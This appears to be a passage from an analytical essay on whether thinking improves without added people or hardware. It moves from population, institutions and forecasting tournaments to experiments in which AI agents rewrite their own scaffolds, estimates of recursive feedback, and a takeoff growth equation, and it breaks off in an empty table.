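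The gains from notation soon ran out within any single domain. An Italian arithmetic book of 1478 teaches long multiplication much as schools do today, and five centuries of effort have hardly improved the method for someone with a pen. Progress continued because mathematicians moved into new domains and invented notations for them, including vectors and formal logic. The record looks like a series of large gains, each of which could be extended only a little, with no visible limit to the series. That is more encouraging for software-only improvement than the results of schooling or memory training, where one gain hardly ever made the next one possible.

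The most important follow-on gain, however, came through new equipment. In the mid-nineteenth century, George Boole devised an algebra for logic, with symbols that stand for true and false. In 1937, Claude Shannon showed that engineers could use it to design electrical switching circuits, the kind computers are made of. An improvement in notation thus contributed to Nordhaus's factor of 2 trillion, but only because people were free to build the machines.

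## Whether institutions improved thinking or added people and tools

Shannon learned Boole's algebra in a philosophy course some ninety years after Boole first published it. He could build on it because printers, libraries and a university had kept it available. The largest gains in the human record belong to societies that store and combine ideas like this, but those societies also grew. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses estimates that put the world's population at about 170 million in the year 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Presses, telescopes and computers became more common too. To find out how much institutions improved thinking, we have to separate their effect from the effects of about 30 times as many people and far better equipment.

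### What a constant number of researchers can achieve

Any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers to run it, but somebody has to write the code only once. More researchers therefore mean more ideas for everybody. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, Jones's equation for the pace of discovery is

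growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve.

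Suppose the number of researchers stays constant while A is growing by 2% a year. By the time the growth rate has halved, A has risen by a factor of 2^(1/β), which takes 1/(0.02 × β) years. Jones reports estimates of β for several fields:

| Field | β | Rise in A before growth halves | Years until growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 32 times | 250 |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 1.26 times | 17 |
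| Corn and soybeans | about 6 | 1.12 times | 8 |

Each further halving takes twice as long as the one before, so growth slows but never stops. The table also shows that, depending on β, the same fixed group of people could improve a technology enormously or hardly at all.

To keep up the pace, a constant number of researchers would have to keep getting better at research. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of education then multiply productivity by about 2.7, but the next generation also studies for twenty years and gets the same 2.7. For ability to grow exponentially, a child whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence of this, and points out that such learning would have made economic growth speed up as schooling lengthened during the twentieth century, which didn't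 happen.

### Population and the pace of invention

Kremer's evidence that more people produce more inventions starts from a model in which everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which increased the population rather than income per person. The model therefore predicts that the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size, which makes growth faster than exponential.

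Population growth did speed up. Kremer puts it at less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s before falling. But growth rose less with population than the model predicts. In Kremer's figures, 50 million people in 1000 BC were increasing by 0.14% a year, and 610 million people in 1700 by 0.33%, so growth was only 2.4 times as fast with twelve times as many people. The estimates for early periods are very rough. Technology also raises population in this model, so a correlation between the two can't show how much population raises technology.

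Kremer therefore looked for societies that couldn't learn from each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from one another. Larger regions presumably began with more people. When Europeans reached the other regions about 11,500 years later, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area: the Old World, the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, Australia, then Tasmania. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

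Those odds overstate the evidence for a population effect because they treat every order as equally likely. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals that people can farm, and much of Australia is desert. When Kremer calibrated the model on the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, less than a sixth of his estimate of 0.36. The comparison makes some effect of population likely but does little to establish its size.

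### Tasmania

Henrich (2004) used Tasmania to argue that a population can be too small even to keep the skills it has. People reached the island about 34,000 years ago over a land bridge that the sea later covered. According to Kremer, Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. They had also stopped making bone tools. *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (Per Square Mile, 2012) quotes a summary of Henrich's conclusion that the population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills.

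In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original because the skill is difficult, but a few people exceed their teacher through luck or insight. The larger the population, the better its best copy is likely to be. With N learners, a typical copying loss L and a spread s between copies, average skill changes in each generation by about

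s × (ln N + 0.577) − L

A skill therefore survives only if L/s is less than ln N + 0.577. The limit is about 8.9 for 4,000 people. It would be 12.8 for 200,000 people, roughly Kremer's figure for mainland Australia, if they could all learn from each other. A skill with an L/s of 10 would then last on the mainland but decay in Tasmania.

This limits how difficult a skill a society of fixed size can maintain, whereas Jones's equation has no such limit. The limit rises if people learn to copy better. If drawings, writing or schools halved the copying loss, 4,000 people could keep skills with an L/s of up to 17.7. Without better copying, the island would have needed about 28 million people to keep those skills. In this model, better teaching can raise the limit far more than any plausible population growth, and a population that copied perfectly, as computers copy files, would have no limit.

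It is unclear whether this happened in Tasmania. Nineteenth-century estimates of its population before colonisation ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000. Bone tools disappeared thousands of years after the sea cut off the island, so any effect of isolation was slow. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers make complex tools where their food supply is risky, and that Tasmanians may have needed them less. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider archaeological evidence and rejected population size as a general explanation for cultural change. Kremer himself notes that Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, after millennia of isolation.

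The idea that larger groups can be better at preserving knowledge has more support than its application to Tasmania, which is one case with several possible explanations. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the net.

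### Better organisation of the people available

Population can't explain why modern science arose when and where it did. Kremer's figures show no growth in world population between 1600 and 1650, yet in those years Kepler published his laws of planetary motion, Napier his logarithms and Descartes his geometry. In 1600 China had 160 million people, far more than Europe.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives much of the credit to changes in how Europeans shared knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he argues that it became much easier to find out what other people knew. Scholars wrote to each other across borders and, from 1665, published results in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in London. They gained reputation by publishing a discovery instead of keeping it secret, and they increasingly described experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them. Craftsmen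 could learn from encyclopaedias and manuals what masters had once taught only to their apprentices.

Experiments could bring large gains without new equipment. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind took 12 sailors with scurvy and gave each of six pairs a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The sailors and the fruit were already available, and Lind added the comparison. But the British navy's failings as an institution delayed the benefit by almost half a century. It didn't order lemon juice for its crews until 1795.

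Division of labour let people with little training contribute to difficult work. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous new mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people worked out starting values, and sixty to eighty others filled in the rest by addition and subtraction. Someone who can't multiply can extend a list of square numbers in the same way. The gaps between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, so each gap is 2 larger than the last. The next gap is 9, and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25.

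These changes also needed paper, presses and instruments. Nobody has separated the causes for the seventeenth century, but Jones has made what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation for the United States since the 1950s, when income per person grew by about 2% a year:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
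| Less waste of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| More people | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

The figure for wasted talent comes mainly from falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. In total, 1.7 of the 2 points came from using people differently rather than having more of them. The calculation treats new machines as a result of these changes and does not count them separately. If machines account for a third of production, as economists often assume, the same changes without extra machines would have added about 1.1 points. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the growth could have happened with no additional people or machines.

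That estimate is probably too high, because many inventions are useless without new equipment, and some of the research was done in other countries with growing populations. It also measures production, not the quality of thinking. Still, it suggests that better organisation contributed a lot. But these gains can't continue indefinitely, which is a problem for a long takeoff. The share of people in research can't exceed 100%, and nobody can study for longer than a lifetime. In the long run, Jones's model leaves population as the only source of growth.

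### The forecasting tournament

Randomly assigning people to different arrangements is a cleaner way to study organisation. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) did this on a large scale in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. A US intelligence research agency had asked five university groups, including theirs, to find the best way to forecast world events. Over two years, their volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could change their forecasts until a question closed, on average 102 days after it opened.

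The researchers graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

In the first year, 1,593 people took part in the conditions the paper reports. The researchers randomly assigned them along two lines:

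- **Training.** Some had none. Some took a 45-minute course on imagining different scenarios, and others a 45-minute course on probability. The probability course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.
- **Contact.** Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Team members could share news and criticise each other's reasons, and they received extra instruction in how to do this well.

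For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

| Condition | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sees the crowd's forecasts, no training | 0.39 | not tested |
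| Sees the crowd's forecasts, probability training | 0.34 | not tested |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Elite team | not tested | 0.19 |

Training alone cut the error by 8 to 10%, teamwork alone by about 18%, and the two together by 25 to 28%. Scenario training helped less than probability training. The benefits remained after the researchers adjusted for how early and how often people made their forecasts. All these people had ordinary brains and could use the internet, so this is good evidence that better methods and organisation can improve judgement on fixed hardware. The training course took only 45 minutes, yet its effect lasted for months. Brain training took many more hours and achieved less, perhaps because it aimed at mental capacity instead of teaching a method for the task.

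The elite teams' errors were half those of untrained people working alone and about a third below those of trained ordinary teams. But no comparable group of top forecasters went on working alone, so the effect of selecting talented people can't be separated from the effect of putting them together. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, so talent mattered. Effort also mattered. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61, so the elite teams had more input as well as a better method.

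The group also improved its results by using better statistics to combine forecasts. It gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%. Suppose two people start at even odds, see different, independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Each piece of evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, or 84%. A simple average would give only 70% because it doesn't combine the two pieces of evidence.

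Some errors were impossible for any organisation to remove. One question was whether government forces would be involved in a fatal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20% and lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. That left the trained teams with a very poor score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues say nobody knows how close their methods come to producing the best possible forecasts.

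### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

The tournament tested one kind of task, so it couldn't show whether some groups do better across many kinds, as people with high IQs tend to. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in a 2010 paper in *Science*. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the conversation more evenly.

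If this is right, a society could raise its general ability by changing how people talk to each other. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that, in their own experiments, the intelligence of individual members explained most of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies and found little support for a general factor. Woolley and other researchers replied in 2021 after analysing 22 studies and more than 1,300 groups. They again found the factor, and gave more weight to how members worked together than to their individual skill.

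Even the favourable results mostly compare groups that happened to differ, so they don't show that teaching a group to take turns would make it better at everything. The forecasting tournament is stronger evidence because the researchers changed how forecasters were organised, but it measured improvement on only one task.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) notes that a group can outperform each of its members and still need more total work than one system with the same combined resources, because members have to spend some of their effort organising themselves. In the tournament, teams attempted fewer questions than people working alone.

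### Falling research productivity

None of these experiments followed a group that used its better judgement to find still better methods, so we have to return to whole fields of research for evidence on whether gains compound. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the speed of progress in many industries with the number of researchers behind it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

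In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses this result and similar ones to argue against a fast takeoff. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the careless fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar achieved about half as much. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these and other studies and finds the same pattern in most of them.

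The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips happened over 40 years in which chips doubled every two years, an improvement of about a millionfold. On average, each of those 20 doublings took only about 15% more research than the one before, which is what a β of 0.2 means. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3, so each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research as the one before.

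Jones's equation also gives a rough estimate of how much chips would have improved if the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level. With a λ of 1, they would have improved about 800-fold in 40 years instead of a millionfold, or almost ten doublings instead of twenty. If extra researchers partly duplicated each other's work, the fixed group would have come closer to the real record. So a constant number of people might have achieved half the doublings or more, although they would still have needed new factories. Thorstad's cases show that progress gets harder, but chips, at least, could have improved several hundredfold before the added difficulty slowed progress to about a quarter of its original speed.

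These figures are also relevant to Yudkowsky's example of chips that design their own successors. In that example, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. The figure is 1.15 times for chips and 8 times for the economy as a whole. Whether AI progress would accelerate depends on which of the two AI software more closely resembles, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the same equation to that question.

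Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that steady percentage growth is an arbitrary standard. Perhaps the test should be whether the same number of researchers can keep adding the same absolute amount. By that standard, chip research became more productive, because each doubling added more transistors than all the earlier ones together. But Jones points out that for the economy as a whole, with a β of 3, even equal absolute improvements in productivity get harder to achieve.

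Progress can accelerate even as productivity falls, as Sunehag explains. Writing, printing and computer networks let more people work on each problem with more stored knowledge, and for long periods this outweighed the rising difficulty. The speed-up of the past few centuries is therefore not evidence that progress would have accelerated in a society of constant size. The best measurements suggest that such a society would have kept improving at a falling percentage rate, but they cover only about the past hundred years and can't rule out a period of acceleration in Newton's time.

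### Harder problems or worse institutions

*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, contrasts two economists' explanations of the slowdown. Robert Gordon treats it as natural, while Tyler Cowen expects it to pass. The difference matters for AI because hard problems would also slow down an AI doing research, but the AI wouldn't necessarily inherit the bad habits of universities and companies.

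Nintil, a blog on science and technology, raises the possibility that companies such as Intel became worse at research. That may be true of some companies, but it's less convincing as a general explanation, because research productivity fell in seed breeding, medicine and electronics, which have very different institutions. Nintil also mentions a follow-up study that found the same trend outside the United States. So many organisations are unlikely to have got worse at the same time unless they all copied the same mistakes.

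The evidence from drug development is mixed. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues, who collected the figures Thorstad uses, offered several explanations for the fall in productivity. One was that the problem had become harder, because a new drug has to be better than the good, cheap drugs that already exist. They also blamed more cautious regulators, and companies that hired too freely and relied too much on mass screening of molecules. Thorstad attributes the fall to ideas getting harder to find, which is only part of their explanation. In 2020, Scannell and other researchers reported that productivity had risen again since about 2010, so at least some of the decline was reversible.

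Progress may also make researchers less productive, because as a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the equation) called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. Newcomers can study for longer, or specialise and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones found signs of both in records of US inventors. The age at which inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, teams were growing by about 17% per decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to move between fields.

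The longer training can't explain much of the fall in research productivity by itself. At that rate, inventors lose about six years per century from a working life of perhaps forty, or 15%, while productivity in some fields fell by 90% or more. Specialisation could reduce productivity more, because a discovery that requires two distant fields has to wait until the right people meet. Institutions also cause some of the delay in researchers' careers. The average age at which US biomedical scientists with a PhD won their first major government grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to about 42 three decades later, surely in part because of queues and cautious committees.

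Rising difficulty is the best explanation for most of the decline because it fits so many fields, but nobody has measured how much of the decline it accounts for. The β estimated from human research combines the difficulty of the problems with the effects of longer training, narrower specialists and slower committees. An AI that can copy everything it has learned to each new researcher would avoid much of the burden of knowledge. Its β should therefore be somewhat lower than the human one for the same problems, unless committees also slow down large groups of AI systems.

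## What AI systems gain when only their software changes

Most of the ways in which people have improved their thinking have a rough counterpart in current AI systems.

| Human method | AI counterpart | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory techniques and notation | Written reasoning, stored notes, better scaffolds | Unchanged |
| Schooling and practice | Further training | Adjusted |
| Institutions that divide work | Many copies of a model working together | Unchanged |
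| None | New architectures and training methods on the same chips | Trained afresh |

The change in the last row has no human counterpart because nobody could redesign how a brain learns. It may also produce the largest gains, since *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cautiously estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year.

Even where a counterpart exists, the match is loose. Steve Faloon and the runner who copied his system both needed long practice, but a scaffold needs none. A developer can install a better one in every copy of a model by copying some files, and can remove it if it does harm.

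AI systems also work faster than people. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Sunehag, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second over the 88 hours, while a person speaks at three or four. The proof took enormous computing power as well as organisation, so we can't tell from it how much organisation adds on a fixed set of chips.

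Improvement is also easier to measure in AI systems. People remember a test they have already taken, which is one reason brain-training studies need control groups, but researchers can restore an AI system to its exact earlier state and run it again with one thing changed. They can do this cheaply only where a machine can check the answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 cases of AI systems improving themselves across 22 fields. In 53 of them, success meant passing a test, doing well in a simulation or reproducing a known result. Eight fields had no cases. The evidence on AI self-improvement therefore comes almost entirely from work with clear scores, as does the evidence on memory training.

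### More ability or more computation

A new scaffold can raise a model's score without making better use of the chips. If it makes the model solve each problem five times and pick the best answer, the score goes up, but the same chips get through only about a fifth as many problems. Sunehag addresses this by comparing what systems achieve at each level of computation. Extra computation moves a system along its existing performance curve, while training or a better procedure can raise the curve.

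A model that writes down the partial results of 35 × 67 is like a pupil working on paper. Sunehag notes that writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's results on problems with several steps. This works even when the written steps don't accurately show what determined the answer. But every extra word takes computation, so a fair comparison has to include that computation.

Tan and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improve itself in several ways without help from any other model. They gave each method the same total of tokens, chip time and checks. When the model edited only its scaffold, its average score on four tests of programming, science and mathematics rose by 6.6 points. Training its weights added 3.9 points, and combining scaffold edits, training and self-generated data added 10.9.

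They also had six leading models edit their own scaffolds, since they couldn't change those models' weights. All six improved, by 5.6 to 9.2 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line. Scaffold changes can therefore help strong models as well as weak ones. However, any added instructions require extra computation, because the model has to process them again every time it uses them.

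### An agent that rewrites its own code

If an AI agent can program, and its scaffold is a program, it can try to improve its scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this. The name refers to an older theoretical idea, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so the new system tests each change instead:

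1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. Have a second model study the parent's failed attempts and propose one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make that change in a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent on 10 programming problems, and on more if it does well.
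6. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Then return to step 2.

An agent produced in step 4 may later become a parent and do the editing, so an agent that programs better may also be better at improving agents. The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive never change.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a test made up of real problems from software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a test made up of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part of the system changed.

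| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The Polyglot sample had only 50 problems, so the best of 80 agents owed its score there partly to luck. On the full Polyglot test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

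The successful changes were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem and used another model to choose between them, so part of the gain comes from the extra computation used on each problem.

When the starting agent made every change, progress on SWE-bench tapered off early, while the full system kept improving for longer. Its best agent descended from one that appeared in round 56 and scored below its own parent, so the system was still finding improvements in the last 24 rounds. Nobody knows how much more it would have improved with further rounds. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

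### Gains at a fixed budget

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes two successors to this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, the survey's example of an agent that evolves while running, builds new tools for itself mid-task.

The clearest evidence about fixed hardware comes from AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Each new version of the agent gets the same amount of money per task to cover the model's tokens and running its programs, so a higher score has to come from a better method.

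In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, each of which beat every earlier version. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's own agent, which people had spent two years developing.

Much of the improvement concerned what the agent remembered. At every step, the starting agent gave the model a complete history of its attempts, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent gave the model a short summary instead, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. It also returned to its best solution every five steps and tried to improve it with a different strategy, which helps when the current approach has stalled.

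The seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence of steady progress than they seem. The best result so far keeps rising in any long search, just as memory records rise when more people compete. Suppose someone draws 100 agents at random from a pool whose quality never changes. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, which gives

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

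new records on average. The three full runs of AIDE² accepted seven, four and two rewrites, an average of 4.3.

The gains were nevertheless real. On four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites, the final agent matched or beat the company's own agent. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them, so most of the gain that carried over may have come in the first half of the run.

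### Whether the improver gets better

*What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that a system can produce better and better agents without getting better at producing them. Good's argument requires the improver itself to improve, which did not happen in the main run of AIDE², where the same agent, the company's own, proposed every rewrite.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by letting the agent from step 47 propose the rewrites. They ran it and the company's agent three times each, all from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the company's agent. Runs with the step-47 agent got close to their final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied too much between runs to establish a difference.

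In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well a system improves programs separately from how well it does the task. Their system combines a program that does a task with one that edits both the task program and itself. They froze the editing program, gave it 50 rounds to produce better task programs, and recorded how much the best one gained over the starting program on new problems.

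In one experiment, improvers that had developed while working on paper reviews and robot training were set to improve programs that grade solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. The original improver typically produced no gain in 50 rounds, while the developed ones raised accuracy from 0 to 63%. Transferring only the improver raised accuracy by 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the task program. The developed improvers kept records of which versions had worked and notes on why, which are useful in any field.

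That is good evidence that skill at improving can transfer, but the effect is smaller than the 63-point gain suggests. The starting programs scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The head start also mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep changing, the developed ones reached 64% and the original one 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

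Tan and colleagues found a clearer advantage from letting a system revise its own policy for choosing changes. They gave their small model five rounds of self-improvement, with the same budget each round, and tested it with and without this revision. In the second round, starting from the same system, the revised policy gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9. Over all five rounds, the model gained 26.2 points with revision and 20.7 without it. Gains shrank in both versions, falling to 1.5 points or less by the fifth round with revision and by the fourth without it.

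These comparisons allow a rough estimate of the recursion factor, k. If the gain is g when the improver is fixed and g/(1 − k) when the improver also improves, then k is 1 minus the ratio of the first gain to the second.

| Experiment | Gain, fixed improver | Gain, improving improver | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 19 points | 30 points | 0.37 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot sample | 14 points | 24 points | 0.42 |
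| MetaRSI, five rounds | 20.7 points | 26.2 points | 0.21 |

The first two values are probably too high, because the full Darwin Gödel Machine cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the version with a fixed improver. All three depend on few runs and on tests with a maximum score, which limits later gains. Still, they suggest feedback well above zero and well below 1, whereas Faloon's training had almost none.

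None of these experiments let an AI redesign how its model learns. They mostly test changes to scaffolds, where Yudkowsky expected weak feedback. MetaRSI included training, but only with a fixed set of recipes. Yudkowsky's prediction that changes to the learning method would feed back more strongly remains untested.

### How much AlphaEvolve fed back

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, sped up the training of the models it uses. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

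The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Running 23% faster cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have cut training time by only about 5%.

The feedback was much smaller still. If each training run takes 1% less work, the same chips can do about 1% more training. If the improvements AlphaEvolve finds rise in proportion to computing power, the next gain would be 1.01% instead of 1%. The extra 0.01 percentage points are a hundredth of the first gain, so k is about 0.01, compared with 0.2 for Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Google Cloud says this recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and including it raises k to about 0.017.

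This calculation leaves out the saving in human labour, which may matter more. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. If a shortage of engineers is holding back research, this saving could speed research up by much more than 1%. Small savings also compound, so a hundred separate savings of 1% would let the same chips do 2.7 times as much work. Each would have to come from a part of the program that still had room for improvement.

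### Transfer and ceilings

People who did memory training or brain training improved a lot on the trained task and almost not at all on others. Gains from better AI scaffolds transfer more widely, but not reliably. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a gain nearly 90% as large as the one the system achieved by working on Polyglot directly. The best agent it developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%, which is 15% of the direct gain.

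Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved scaffolds to models that had not powered the agents during testing:

| Test and new model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Polyglot scaffold had evolved in tests with o3-mini, which scored 14.2% with the original scaffold. Both Claude models scored more than twice that with the original scaffold, so the evolved version may mainly have fixed a problem specific to o3-mini. A method that helps one model may be useless to another, just as running times are a poor memory code for someone who doesn't run.

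AIDE² gives a more encouraging example. Some of its largest gains came in improving a weather-forecasting program, although none of the tasks used to select its rewrites involved weather or physics. But the work was still rewriting code to raise a measured score, so the gains carried over to a new subject, not to a very different kind of task. *RSI-Env* (2026), which let AI agents modify both their scaffolds and their weights, found that gains on the target test sometimes came with losses on others, and that stronger improvers did not consistently get better results.

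The largest gains also tend to come first, as they did in memory sports. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately simple agent, and AIDE² began with a stripped-down version of an older agent. When Zhang and colleagues applied Hyperagents to a mathematics grader that people had already designed carefully, its accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

So scaffolds show much of the human pattern, in that early gains are large and returns soon diminish, but their gains transfer better than gains from mental training. In this respect they are more like notation, which anyone can use on a whole class of problems, than like Faloon's code for digits.

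The limits on improvement are also easier to raise for AI systems than for people. In *RSI-Env*, one system raised its score on a test of factual questions from 82% to 85% by changing its scaffold. It then used the new scaffold to write 48 training examples, and training on them raised the score to 88%. A person who has exhausted one method has to find another for the same brain, but developers can train a better model for the same chips and keep the scaffold.

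## Measured returns to AI software research

Developers have been training better models with less computation for years. Several groups have used this record to estimate whether progress in AI software could speed itself up on a fixed set of chips. The comparison with human history matters mainly because their estimates are imprecise.

### When progress speeds itself up

The estimates start from Jones's equation for the pace of discovery. With A as algorithmic efficiency and L as the amount of research labour, it becomes

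growth rate of A = L^a / A^b

The exponent a replaces Jones's λ, for duplicated work, and b replaces his β, for ideas that get harder to find. Now suppose AI systems do the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L rises in proportion to A. In units that make L equal to A,

growth rate of A = A^a / A^b = A^(a − b)

Growth now accelerates if the returns to research, r = a/b, are above 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

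Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If b is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each takes 1.11 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, then take this long:

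| Research labour | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
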